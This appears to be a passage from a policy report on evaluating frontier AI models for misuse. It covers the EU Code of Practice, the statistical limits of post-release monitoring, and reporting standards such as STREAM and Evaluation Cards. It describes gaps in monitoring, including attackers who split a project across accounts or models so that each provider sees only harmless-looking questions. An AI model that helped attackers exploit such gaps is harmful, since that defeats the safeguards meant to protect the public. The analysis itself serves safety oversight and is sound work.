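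### Watching for misuse

After release, developers can look for the harm directly. The Code's examples of monitoring include user reports, rewards for finding flaws, searches of public forums and known malware, and privacy-protecting usage records. Signatories must give independent evaluators free access to the most capable version on the market and to the version with the fewest safeguards, unless the model qualifies as similarly safe to an earlier one. A developer generally can't delay publication of the evaluators' findings by more than 30 business days.

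Monitoring can reveal attackers' methods that no test included. A developer can add these methods to its next test so that the test covers more of real use.

It is much harder to conclude anything from an absence of detected misuse, because the conclusion depends on how much misuse the monitoring catches. If it catches each incident independently with the same probability, the number it could have missed is:

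| Share of incidents that monitoring catches | Most incidents compatible with detecting none (95% confidence) |
| --- | --- |
| 90% | 1 |
| 50% | 4 |
| 20% | 13 |
| 10% | 28 |

A developer could estimate the first column by having staff send mock attacks through ordinary accounts without telling the monitoring team. Houston's forensic laboratory tests its examiners in much the same way. The estimate would apply only to attacks like the mock ones, and real attackers may be better at hiding.

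False alarms also limit monitoring. Suppose 100 of a system's 100 million users are attackers, and monitoring flags 99% of them and 0.1% of everyone else. It would flag 99 attackers and about 100,000 innocent users, so only about one flag in 1,000 would be correct. Investigators could not look closely at every case, and requiring stronger evidence for each flag would miss more attackers.

Developers cannot see some misuse. When people run published weights on their own computers, the developer has no record of their requests. An attacker can also split a project among several accounts or several companies' models, so that each company sees only a few harmless-looking questions. Forum searches and outside reports may catch some of this misuse, but often only after someone has caused harm.

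### What current standards require

The EU Code requires evaluations to have external validity, which it defines as results that can serve as a "proxy for model behaviour outside the evaluation environment". Developers may demonstrate this by documenting the test environment, how it differs from the real world, and how varied it is. This documentation is useful, but a developer could describe every difference accurately and still have no evidence that the results hold in the real world. The Code is more demanding about internal validity. Its examples include adequate sample sizes, measures of statistical power and repeated runs under different conditions.

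Other parts of the Code help fill the gap. Developers must explain, in a report to the AI Office, their uncertainties and assumptions about how people will use the model and build it into other systems, which amounts to putting the linking assumption in writing. They must also include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, and the AI Office can ask for more. At least once a year, they must review whether their procedures still suit how people use their models now and are likely to use them over the next 12 months.

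The Code also has an exemption that can weaken all this. A developer doesn't need outside evaluators for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. The new model must score no higher on relevant quick benchmarks, apart from minor increases that don't materially raise the risk, and must not create materially different risk scenarios. A model can serve as the reference if it was on the market before the Code's publication, the developer knows enough about it, and the developer has no other reason to think its risks unacceptable. The case for the new model's safety may then rest on years of apparently harmless use of the reference model, even though monitoring can miss harm.

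In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) propose a reporting standard for chemical and biological benchmarks, which they developed with 23 experts. Under this standard, developers should state which threat each test is relevant to and which results would "rule in" or "rule out" a dangerous capability. They should also identify the exact model version, the elicitation methods and any safeguards active during the test.

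STREAM also asks developers to state what evidence would prove their conclusions wrong, whether they wrote this down in advance, and how they expect models to perform in the near future. If a developer predicts that no novice will complete a certain task with the model's help, a later trial can refute the prediction. If publishing a detail could help attackers, McCaslin and colleagues suggest that the developer instead give it to an independent body, such as a government AI institute, which would confirm in the public report that it has seen it.

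The standard covers only the quality of the report, so others must judge the evaluation itself. Its summary checklist has no item directly about how the test conditions differ from those after release. A developer could therefore get full marks for clearly reporting a test that has little to do with real attackers, although readers would at least have a better chance of noticing.

*Evaluation Cards* covers AI benchmarks of all kinds. Its framework, drawn from a review of 52 papers, includes the purpose of a test, its intended context and its validity. The project's online tool collects only what evaluators are likely to have published, so it leaves out many decisions made before or during a test. The researchers applied the tool to 635 benchmarks, and the median benchmark had only 10.7% of the documentation they looked for.

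The project also found that 98.2% of the combinations of model and benchmark had results from only one party. When several organisations had reported the same measure, their results differed by more than the project's 5% threshold in about half of the cases. These figures aren't specific to dangerous-capability evaluations, and different settings may explain many of the gaps. But if a score can change this much when another organisation runs the same benchmark, evaluators need good evidence before assuming it will hold for unknown users.
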